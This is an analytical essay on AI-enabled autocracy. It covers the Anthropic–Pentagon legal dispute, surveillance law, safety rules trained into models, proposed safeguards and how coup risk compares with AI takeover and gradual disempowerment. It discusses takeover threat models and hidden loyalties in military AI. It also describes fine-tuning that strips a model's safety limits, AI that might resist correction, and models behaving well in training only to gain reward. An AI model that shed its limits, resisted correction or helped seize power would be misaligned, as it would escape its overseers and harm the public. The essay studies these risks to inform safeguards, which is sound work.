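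Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. *All Lawful Use*, an essay from the following week, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees against the same two uses. Observers suspected that these guarantees were weaker than the terms Hegseth had just rejected.

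The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning, the under secretary handling the negotiations had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department relied on two statutes.

### Two courts and two statutes

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description.

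The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, dated after the two public announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government stopped relying on the claim that it could. Lin also noted that officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work.

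The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned a 2018 law on the government's technology suppliers, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons for what it did to Claude did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that any supplier could now count as a risk because of openly agreed contract terms.

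The majority relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. The department was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, after a disagreement over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Lin had found similar evidence weak. In the case she examined, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the overseas operation.

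Both courts could have read the wording of their statutes correctly, because the statutes differ, but they also disagreed about the department's motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views. Tuli argues in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (2026) that judges need a way to tell genuine security judgements from pretexts. Without one, an official could punish a critic simply by citing national security.

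On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026) expects them to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain. But Judge Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision.

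So a court at least partly restrained a sitting president, and his lawyers appealed its orders. That is encouraging about ordinary abuses of power, but less so about coups. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements, which is fast for a court, but the Soviet coup of 1991 was over in three days.

### Who should set the limits

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The appeals court majority wrote that "in our Republic" the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Soldiers could die if a model stopped working during an operation. The under secretary testified that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one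 of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a critical system.

People who fear AI-enabled autocracy have a further reason to take this seriously, because a company that can veto military decisions has power that nobody elected it to hold. According to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too vast and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware. If so, officials can't rule out the hidden loyalties that Forethought warns about. But the same is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the only difference it still relied on was its distrust of Anthropic.

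Anthropic's best argument is that it never asked to run military operations. It was selling a product on terms the department had already accepted, it knew the product's failings, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. The appeal to voters is also weakest in the cases that Anthropic's two limits cover. A government that watches all its citizens can learn who is organising against it, and may use that knowledge to avoid losing the next election. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

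The two arguments are largely compatible. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide what its army does, but that doesn't entitle it to ruin a company that declines to help. Lin made this point when she wrote that the department was free to choose another vendor. The elected government also includes the legislature. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* argues that a Cabinet secretary and a chief executive should not set the limits of military AI by bargaining. An act of Congress would bind every supplier and every future secretary, whereas Anthropic's contract covered only its own product.

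The weakness of company refusals is clear from what happened next. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and he was right. Suppose that five companies can supply a suitable model and that each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one agrees is:

1 − 0.8^5 = 67 per cent

In practice the choices aren't independent, because each company that agrees makes it harder for the others to refuse. Companies also change their minds. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge against AI weapons in February 2025. A refusal can't reliably keep AI from a determined government, but it may delay that government and reveal to the public what it wanted. In this case it also led employees of OpenAI and Google to file a brief supporting a competitor.

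### What American law allows

An agreement to permit "all lawful uses" allows any surveillance that is legal, and a great deal of surveillance is legal in the United States.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mostly asked whether a person could reasonably expect privacy, and people usually can't expect it for what they knowingly show the public. In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people also lose most of this protection for information they give to a bank or telephone company. It limited that rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company.

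*Carpenter* was about data that police had forced a company to hand over. Data brokers sell similar information, collected from phone apps, to anyone who pays. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it had bought location data, including data from Americans' phones, and did not think it needed a warrant. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended.

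The rules on monitoring public speech also have many gaps. Federal wiretap law protects a conversation if the speakers reasonably expect that nobody is recording it. That may cover a quiet talk on a park bench, but not a speech to a crowd or a public post online. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies may keep about how people use their freedom of speech, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement.

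These rules date from a time when an analyst who bought a million people's location histories could study only a few of them. An AI model could search them all and list everyone who visited a mosque, a union office and a protest in the same month. Each purchase might be lawful, but the result would resemble the Xinjiang platform's database. Anthropic was referring to this gap when it told the department that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways existing law never addressed.

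Courts might stop some surveillance. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled eight to seven against a Baltimore police programme that used aircraft to photograph people's movements across the city, because the combined pictures revealed so much about their private lives. But someone has to sue first, and people rarely know that a secret programme has watched them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the journalists and lawyers who sued could not show that the government would intercept their own communications.

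Congress could require a warrant for purchased data and limit the mass analysis of lawful speech. Such a law would restrain a president only if people outside his control could discover that he was breaking it. Inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from within, are supposed to help discover such violations. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them.

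### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act goes much further on paper. Since February 2025 it has banned several practices that make AI useful to an autocrat. It forbids scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated part of life. Police may not use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. The Act also forbids building face databases by scraping the internet, inferring political opinions from biometric data, and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm.

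The EU AI Act's best-known ban covers live face recognition by police in public places. Police may still use it to look for missing people and victims of trafficking or abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, but in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

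These exceptions are fairly narrow, but two other gaps matter more. The ban covers only live recognition, so police can still search recorded footage after a protest, although the Act regulates the software they use as high-risk. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government could try to put its surveillance outside the Act by calling its opponents a threat to national security. The American dispute shows that judges may find it hard to challenge such a label.

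Hungary is a partial test of whether the EU's AI Act can prevent this kind of surveillance. In March 2025 the parliament, which Viktor Orbán's party controlled, passed a law that let the authorities ban the Budapest Pride march and use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this use of face recognition violated the Act. More than 100,000 people marched that June anyway, and the size of the crowd probably protected them more than the Act did.

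European law still has an advantage over American law because some of its enforcers answer to no national leader. The European Commission can take a government to the EU's court, which can impose heavy fines. However, the AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies, and the EU has no police force to switch off a camera. EU pressure works on a government that wants to remain a member and needs EU money, but a ruler who no longer cared about either could ignore it.

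### Rules inside the models

An AI model could hinder a seizure of power by refusing to help, even if no court had detected the plot. Anthropic tries to train Claude to refuse in this way, using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have historically needed, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also absolutely forbids Claude from helping anyone gain extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

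The September 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says that nobody should use the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

The D.C. Circuit found that trained limits had stopped government users' tasks, which is some evidence that such limits work against officials, but those refusals were not about coups. Tests of refusal mostly use plainly harmful requests, and a plotter need not make any. He could ask separate copies of a model for a fuel schedule for army trucks, a map of television transmitters and a memo on emergency powers, all of which are ordinary staff work. A useful test would give a model weeks of realistic work for a general who was slowly preparing a coup, without telling it about the coup, and measure how often it detected the plan and stopped helping.

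Anyone who can retrain a model can remove its limits. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents retraining OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, after which it would follow almost any harmful instruction. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a company's own engineers have far better tools than Qi's team had. If the plotter runs the company, the limits depend on whether his staff will refuse to remove them and whether outsiders would find out. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company accepts that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Governments are among the customers most likely to want them.

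A government might also order the change. LawAI, a legal research institute, distinguishes two demands that Hegseth could have made of Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. He could have required it to supply the existing Claude model without the contract limits, or to retrain the model. The second demand raises the question of whether the law can force a company to supply a product it doesn't make.

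The D.C. Circuit treated restrictions trained into Claude as support for excluding it, although the judges were not considering a coup. The safeguard Forethought most wants in military AI is refusal of unlawful orders. A future secretary could use the court's reasoning to reject any model that might refuse such an order from a president, and buy only models that always obey.

Rules about legitimacy can also help a dictator, who could have a national model trained to treat every protest as an illegitimate seizure of power. The model would then refuse to help his opponents write a leaflet. A model that decides for itself which orders are legitimate is also harder for anyone to control, a serious concern for people who fear AI takeover. Anthropic's answer is that Claude may refuse to take part but should not sabotage or deceive the people overseeing it. A plotter would then lose Claude's help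 but could still use something else.

### Audits, suppliers and second signatures

Forethought's other proposals rely less on the model's judgement. Forethought wants access to the most capable systems to be shared, and independent experts to audit models for hidden loyalties. It also wants armies to buy AI from several developers, and companies to monitor how their own executives and staff use the strongest models.

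These measures should work fairly well against a company chief, because a government can enforce them from outside. If one supplier had secretly made its drones loyal to its chief, the army would still have drones from the others. But the measures are much weaker against a president. He may appoint the auditors' superiors, and he can more easily find an obedient supplier when there are several. Having several suppliers would restrain him only if their systems, or the people in charge of them, had to agree before a weapon could be used inside the country.

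Requiring several officials to approve any change to whom the army's machines obey gives some protection, but less if the president can dismiss officials who refuse. Suppose three officials must approve, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of approving an unlawful change. The chance that all three approve is 0.1 per cent. But a president who could dismiss anyone who refused would keep replacing officials until all three approved. This would take an average of ten candidates for each post, with about 27 refusals in total.

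Refusals by officials can still matter. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, the deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The rule meant to protect the prosecutor failed, but the resignations caused an uproar, and Nixon left office less than ten months later. If software had held those three posts, Nixon could have replaced it without anyone knowing. People should therefore keep the jobs in which refusing matters most, even where AI could do them faster.

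South Korea is a more recent example of a legislature and court using the law to stop a president. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote it down within three hours, and he later lifted it. The Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. But the vote was possible partly because many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Machines that obeyed only the president could have kept the members out, even under the same constitution. The people who set the rules for which orders military AI obeys may therefore have more influence over the next such crisis than judges do.

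Most of Amodei's proposals are legal measures. Besides the chip controls and the democratic coalition, he would accept new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a president with a narrow majority couldn't repeal it, but he could still break it if the people who enforced it obeyed him. Amodei also suggests treating the worst uses of AI surveillance and propaganda as crimes against humanity. This might deter officials who expect to lose power, but it would also give a dictator who had already committed these crimes another reason never to step down.

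Amodei wants AI companies, including his own, to face close public scrutiny and to commit not to stockpile weapons privately or let one person use large amounts of computing power without accountability. These commitments address the right danger, but outsiders must be able to check them, because an executive planning a coup would be especially likely to break them.

### How safeguards can backfire

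A government can use any power it has over AI companies to punish those that refuse its demands. Congress passed both supply-chain statutes because it feared attacks on military and federal computer systems, but Hegseth used them in a dispute with an American company over contract terms. A licensing agency that could block dangerous models might also block a model that refused to spy on the opposition. Publishing the agency's reasons, giving its members fixed terms and letting companies appeal to a court would reduce this danger, but these safeguards would not help much if a president could ignore the court.

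Tighter security has a similar drawback. Keeping the best models in a few guarded buildings makes them harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer people who know what the models are doing. Sharing them more widely would expose a plot sooner, but would give more people access to tools for hacking or making weapons. A reasonable compromise is to let auditors, legislators and judges inspect a system and use it under supervision without receiving a copy, and to send records of how executives use it to people those executives can't dismiss.

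Governments may also agree on a goal that doesn't exclude autocracy. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. But a dictator whose AI did what he wanted would satisfy a requirement for human control.

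The compact's sections on disclosure and independent checks could do more against autocracy if the checkers came from outside the country and could report what they found. But the G20 includes China and Russia, which are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their police databases. The compact might achieve more if it banned particular practices, such as giving one person sole command of an automated army. Even governments that distrust one another might accept that rule, because their current leaders could be the first victims of someone who broke it.

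## Whether it is distinct from other AI catastrophes

A government that has prepared for one kind of AI disaster may be unprepared for another. Whether AI-enabled autocracy needs separate preparation depends on which dangers people compare it with, and on whether they compare causes, kinds of harm or remedies. The table compares it with four other dangers. One of them, gradual disempowerment, is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's work, without anyone seizing power.

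| Compared with | Cause | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Different: people direct the AI | Similar loss of power, but extinction is less likely | Partly shared |
| Mass killing by individuals | Similar: people misuse AI that obeys them | Different: lasting rule instead of sudden death | Often in conflict |
| Gradual disempowerment | Different: somebody wants the power | Similar, but a few people keep control | Partly shared |
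| Ordinary dictatorship | Same ambition, fewer helpers needed | Same kind, possibly for longer | Mostly shared |

### AI takeover and human takeover

Davidson thinks a takeover by AI and a takeover by a small group using AI follow almost the same steps. Developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and that AI then seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. The final step might look the same from outside, with hacked command systems and armed robots around the parliament.

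Many of the remedies therefore overlap, including good security and audits for hidden goals. But if a government openly ordered robots that put the president above the law, an audit would find no hidden goals, because the robots would be working as specified.

Other remedies would reduce one risk but increase another. A single national AI project would ease the race between developers, but it would give a few officials control of the best systems. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

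An AI-enabled autocracy could lead to a takeover by the AI itself. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) points out that an AI working for a very powerful ruler would start with much of the power it needed for its own takeover. Concentrated power is also easier to capture in a single strike. Some historians think this is why the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America, where power was more dispersed.

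### If alignment succeeds

As Forethought argues, a coup is possible whether or not developers learn to align AI, but plotters are less likely to use an AI that is obviously misaligned. Success at intent alignment could therefore reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose developers have a 60 per cent chance of success. If they fail, there is a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover and a 2 per cent chance of a lasting human one. If they succeed, the AI never takes over, but the chance of a human takeover rises to 6 per cent because plotters can rely on their tools. The overall chances are:

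AI takeover: 0.4 × 20 = 8 per cent

Human takeover: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4 per cent

If better research raised the chance of alignment succeeding to 90 per cent, the chance of an AI takeover would fall to 2 per cent and the chance of a human takeover would rise to 5.6 per cent. The total risk would drop from 12.4 to 7.6 per cent, so the research would still be well worth doing, but human takeover would account for about three-quarters of the remaining risk. With these figures, alignment would increase the total risk only if the chance of a human takeover with reliable AI were above 22 per cent.

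Sienicki and Sienicki describe a general problem of control as a gap between what AI can do and what people can do to restrain it:

G = C(AI) − C(control)

Sienicki and Sienicki offer this as a way of thinking, since nobody can measure either quantity on a single scale. Their measure of control combines the efforts of developers, governments and other institutions. By that measure, a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI army might seem to have closed the gap, even though his subjects control nothing. They recognise that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended, and that it may need different safeguards from misalignment.

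An AI that refused bad orders would obstruct someone plotting to seize power, but if its values were mistaken, it might also refuse to let anyone correct them.

### Which takeover would be worse

Davidson compares the outcomes of human and AI takeover in Forethought's rough note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), and leans towards the view in its title. He first compares the average person with the average AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life sometimes still does. Developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, and can watch them much more closely than society watches people. He therefore expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

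But most people would never seize power, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. The fair comparison is between a person who would do it and an AI that would. This may count against AI, because its values are much more uncertain. Suppose we score values on a scale where higher is better. People average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below 30 would seize power, the average scores of those who would are:

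People: 26

AI systems: 14

In this example, the AI that takes over is worse than the person who takes over, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

Davidson doubts that real takeovers would work this way. He thinks they depend less on whether an AI's long-term aims are good than on whether it accepts human correction. A takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept correction, but they might still have made it kind. He also expects AI to care about things that people can recognise as valuable.

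He is more pessimistic about the people who might seize power. They would probably be self-obsessed and might be sadistic or vengeful, which he considers less likely in an AI. An AI able to take over the world would also be clever enough to avoid some enormously damaging mistakes, which a human ruler could avoid only by listening to AI advisers.

The weakest part of the argument is its reliance on how today's models behave. Davidson admits that future training may mostly reward AI for finishing automated tasks, such as writing software, and much less for treating people well. An AI trained this way might fill the future with projects that are worthless to humans. A capable model might also behave well because it had learned that developers reward good behaviour, so its kindness in training would be weak evidence of what it would do with complete power.

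In a LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter said that several people on the site had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation. An obvious reason is that a human ruler would probably want other humans to exist.

If that is right, it has the uncomfortable implication that a coup could look like good news if it prevented an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, the expected loss would be 30 per cent, and a coup that removed that chance would reduce the loss to 10 per cent.

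This calculation assumes that the risk of an AI takeover is unrelated to the coup. If an AI helped a plotter win and then handed him power, it was probably obedient, so an AI takeover may have been unlikely anyway. But an attempted coup would give a disloyal AI an excellent opportunity to seize power itself. The plotter would have to trust it with weapons, and he could not ask many people to watch it, because most would oppose his plan.

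### Attacks by individuals and ordinary dictatorship

AI-enabled autocracy does not fit neatly under "misuse", although a ruler who uses AI to find dissidents is misusing a system that obeys them, as is someone who uses it to make a deadly virus. Bales follows a common classification that divides AI harms into misuse, accidents and systemic harms. He lists surveillance and disinformation under misuse, but puts the concentration of wealth and power under systemic harms. People who study only one of these categories may therefore miss how the parts of AI-enabled autocracy work together.

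The harms also happen at different speeds. A virus could kill millions of people within months, and the survivors could then try to rebuild. An autocracy might kill few people in any one year but control a country for generations.

The remedies conflict most over access to powerful AI. Restricting it to a trusted few hinders attackers but helps anyone among those few who wants to seize power. Protecting models from theft helps guard against both dangers.

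AI-enabled autocracy has more in common with ordinary dictatorship than with other AI catastrophes. The ambition, the victims and most of the remedies are the same. The cause would differ clearly only if a ruler no longer needed people who might refuse orders, and no known regime has reached that point. Elections and independent courts would still matter then, but they would need protection from whoever controlled the AI systems.

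### When nobody seizes power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a coup or a machine rebellion. It extends the argument about rulers' dependence on other people to companies and the rest of society. People control institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need their work.

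Suppose a company replaces its accountants with AI because the AI is cheaper, and its competitors do the same to keep up. A government then automates its tax office to deal with the automated companies, and later finds that most of its revenue comes from firms with hardly any employees. It still holds elections, but it has much less reason to care about voters' health, education or approval. Nobody planned this outcome, and each decision made sense to the person who took it.

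Intent alignment would not prevent this, because every AI in the example did what its operator wanted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread across many actors, with no single defining event. A coup, by contrast, is deliberate, involves a small group and usually happens on a particular date. An elected leader who weakens the courts over ten years is somewhere in between.

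AI-enabled autocracy and gradual disempowerment could harm ordinary people in very similar ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bales on three ways AI could disempower people: by exercising power over them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, or by playing the main role in deciding humanity's future. A dictator could disempower people in all three ways too. But the dictator and his allies would keep their own power, whereas gradual disempowerment might eventually leave nobody in charge. Such a world would fall outside the definition of extreme power concentration that Stead and Hobbs use.

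Gradual disempowerment could also make a coup easier. If an army and a civil service already run on AI, a plotter has few people left to persuade. Autocracy could also lead to disempowerment, since a dictator who let his AI advisers make every decision might become a figurehead without noticing.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of control makes the next more likely, but largely leave out human resistance, such as the strikes, political movements and conflicts that might slow or reverse the process. People may even react before the technology arrives, just as frightened customers can ruin a healthy bank by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a social upheaval caused by the expectation of transformative AI a "social singularity".

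This objection is a good one against the idea of a smooth decline in a free country, but it is much weaker where a government uses AI to stop people from organising. Unrest over AI could also help an aspiring autocrat, who could promise to restore order. Autocracy might therefore remove the resistance that would otherwise prevent gradual disempowerment, which is a reason to study the two together.

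Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. These measures would help against autocracy only if they protected the influence of ordinary citizens.

### Many harms at once

Bales argues that catastrophe may come from a "polycrisis", in which several AI harms make one another worse. He claims that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will do much more damage by interacting than they would separately, and that the result could destroy humanity's long-term potential.

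The most important interactions are those that leave society less able to respond. Bales describes four:

- Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies may use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people may be able to protect themselves, and so have less reason to help solve the problem.
- False information may prevent people from agreeing on what is wrong.

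If Bales is right, it may be impossible to say how much of the total risk comes from any one harm. Suppose autonomous weapons alone would create a 1 per cent chance of a permanent autocracy, disinformation alone 2 per cent, and the two together 10 per cent. Eliminating disinformation would reduce the risk by 9 percentage points, and eliminating the weapons would reduce it by 8. Those reductions add up to 17 points, although the total risk was only 10, so a list that gave each harm its own share of the risk would be misleading.

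Bales accepts that people still have to divide the problem somehow. Treating disinformation spread on Monday and disinformation spread on Tuesday as separate harms would be useless. This suggests that autocracy deserves its own category if considering it separately helps people notice dangers or find remedies they would otherwise miss. The example of the robots that openly obey a president meets this condition, because an auditor looking only for misalignment would approve them.

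The polycrisis view is therefore more compatible with treating autocracy separately than it first appears. Bales names three routes from interacting harms to existential catastrophe: extreme power concentration, AI takeover, and a loss of control to many competing AI systems. He tentatively suggests putting particular effort into preventing power concentration, because it contributes to the other two.

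Jedlička's argument shows only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on interactions that make things worse and sets aside those that help, such as an accident that leads to better regulation. He describes a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society collapses. But an efficient autocracy might use the same manipulation and surveillance to prevent that collapse and stay in power.

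### What laws count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. A California Assembly committee described its approach as "very light-touch", since it mainly requires the developers of the most powerful models to be open about safety. The legal text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

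- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a general used obedient drones to kill 500 protesters, the deaths would far exceed the threshold. The massacre would still seem to fall outside the definition, because a human directed the drones, they used ordinary weapons and they did not evade anyone's control. A surveillance system that frightened millions of people without injuring any of them would also seem to fall outside it. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government as well.

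SB 53 might cover a coup that used AI with hidden loyalties. If an army's AI secretly served the head of the company that made it, the AI would be evading its user's control, and the law's definition of a catastrophe could apply if enough people died. The law may also help indirectly, because large developers must explain how they protect unreleased models from tampering by insiders and must assess the risks of using their models internally. But the annual review of the law's definitions, due to start by January 2027, covers which models and developers the law applies to and does not have to reconsider what counts as a catastrophe.

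New York's RAISE Act took a similar approach. The version legislators passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to involve weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

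Definitions of catastrophe based on deaths and damage leave out the possibility that makes AI-enabled autocracy most distinct, which is a catastrophe without a single deadly incident. Legislators may reasonably want clear thresholds, though, and deaths and damage are easier to count than lost freedom. Legislators would also find it hard to define an illegitimate gain of power in a way that every party accepted.

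The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly, partly by its effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should assess four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The code lists concentration of power only as an example of other risks that developers should consider.

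The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, covers manipulation under malicious use and has a chapter on threats to human autonomy. It has no separate chapter on coups or autocracy, although Bengio wrote about the danger in 2023.

### What AI companies test for

The leading AI companies publish frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up its own development, but differ on manipulation.

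OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a major risk. The April 2025 version stopped tracking it and left it to other policies, such as the company's usage rules. That version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations.

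In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but said that nobody understood this ability well enough to include it in the company's commitments. Version 3, from February 2026, describes, among other dangers, AI that could speed up research so much that it rapidly disrupts the global balance of power. This covers a country or company that gains a sudden lead, but not a president who uses ordinary AI workers to replace disloyal officials. Anthropic addresses illegitimate seizures of power more directly in the constitution it uses to train Claude.

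*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that xAI's 2025 framework divides AI risk into malicious use and loss of control. An AI-enabled coup could count as malicious use, but xAI's tests for deception and sycophancy are meant to detect loss of control and would not show whether a model would help its owner take over a country.

These categories influence what companies measure. If a model becomes much better at helping with biological weapons, a framework can require stronger safeguards before release. Without a similar threshold for help with a coup, a company may never test for it, or may test for it but have no rule for acting on the result.

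### What surveys ask experts

AI researchers appear to take AI-enabled autocracy about as seriously as attacks by dangerous groups. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals, and asked how much concern various scenarios deserved. For "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations", 73 per cent answered "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share did so for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These answers measure concern, not probability, so a respondent could give both scenarios the same answer while thinking one much more likely.

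In the same survey, researchers gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Those who received a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the answers depended on the wording or on which researchers received each question.

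It is also unclear whether a permanent dictatorship would count as disempowerment of "the human species". A researcher might include it because nearly everyone would lose power, or exclude it because the dictator would be human. Two researchers who expected the same future could therefore give different answers, and readers can't tell from the 5 per cent figure how much of the risk comes from autocracy.

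Sam Clarke and colleagues came closer to separating the causes in a 2021 survey of 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had contributed to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including war, deliberate misuse other than war, and different forms of AI takeover. The researchers disagreed widely about which was most likely and had little confidence in their estimates. However, misuse covered far more than autocracy, and neither survey included a question about the probability that a small group would use AI to seize lasting power.
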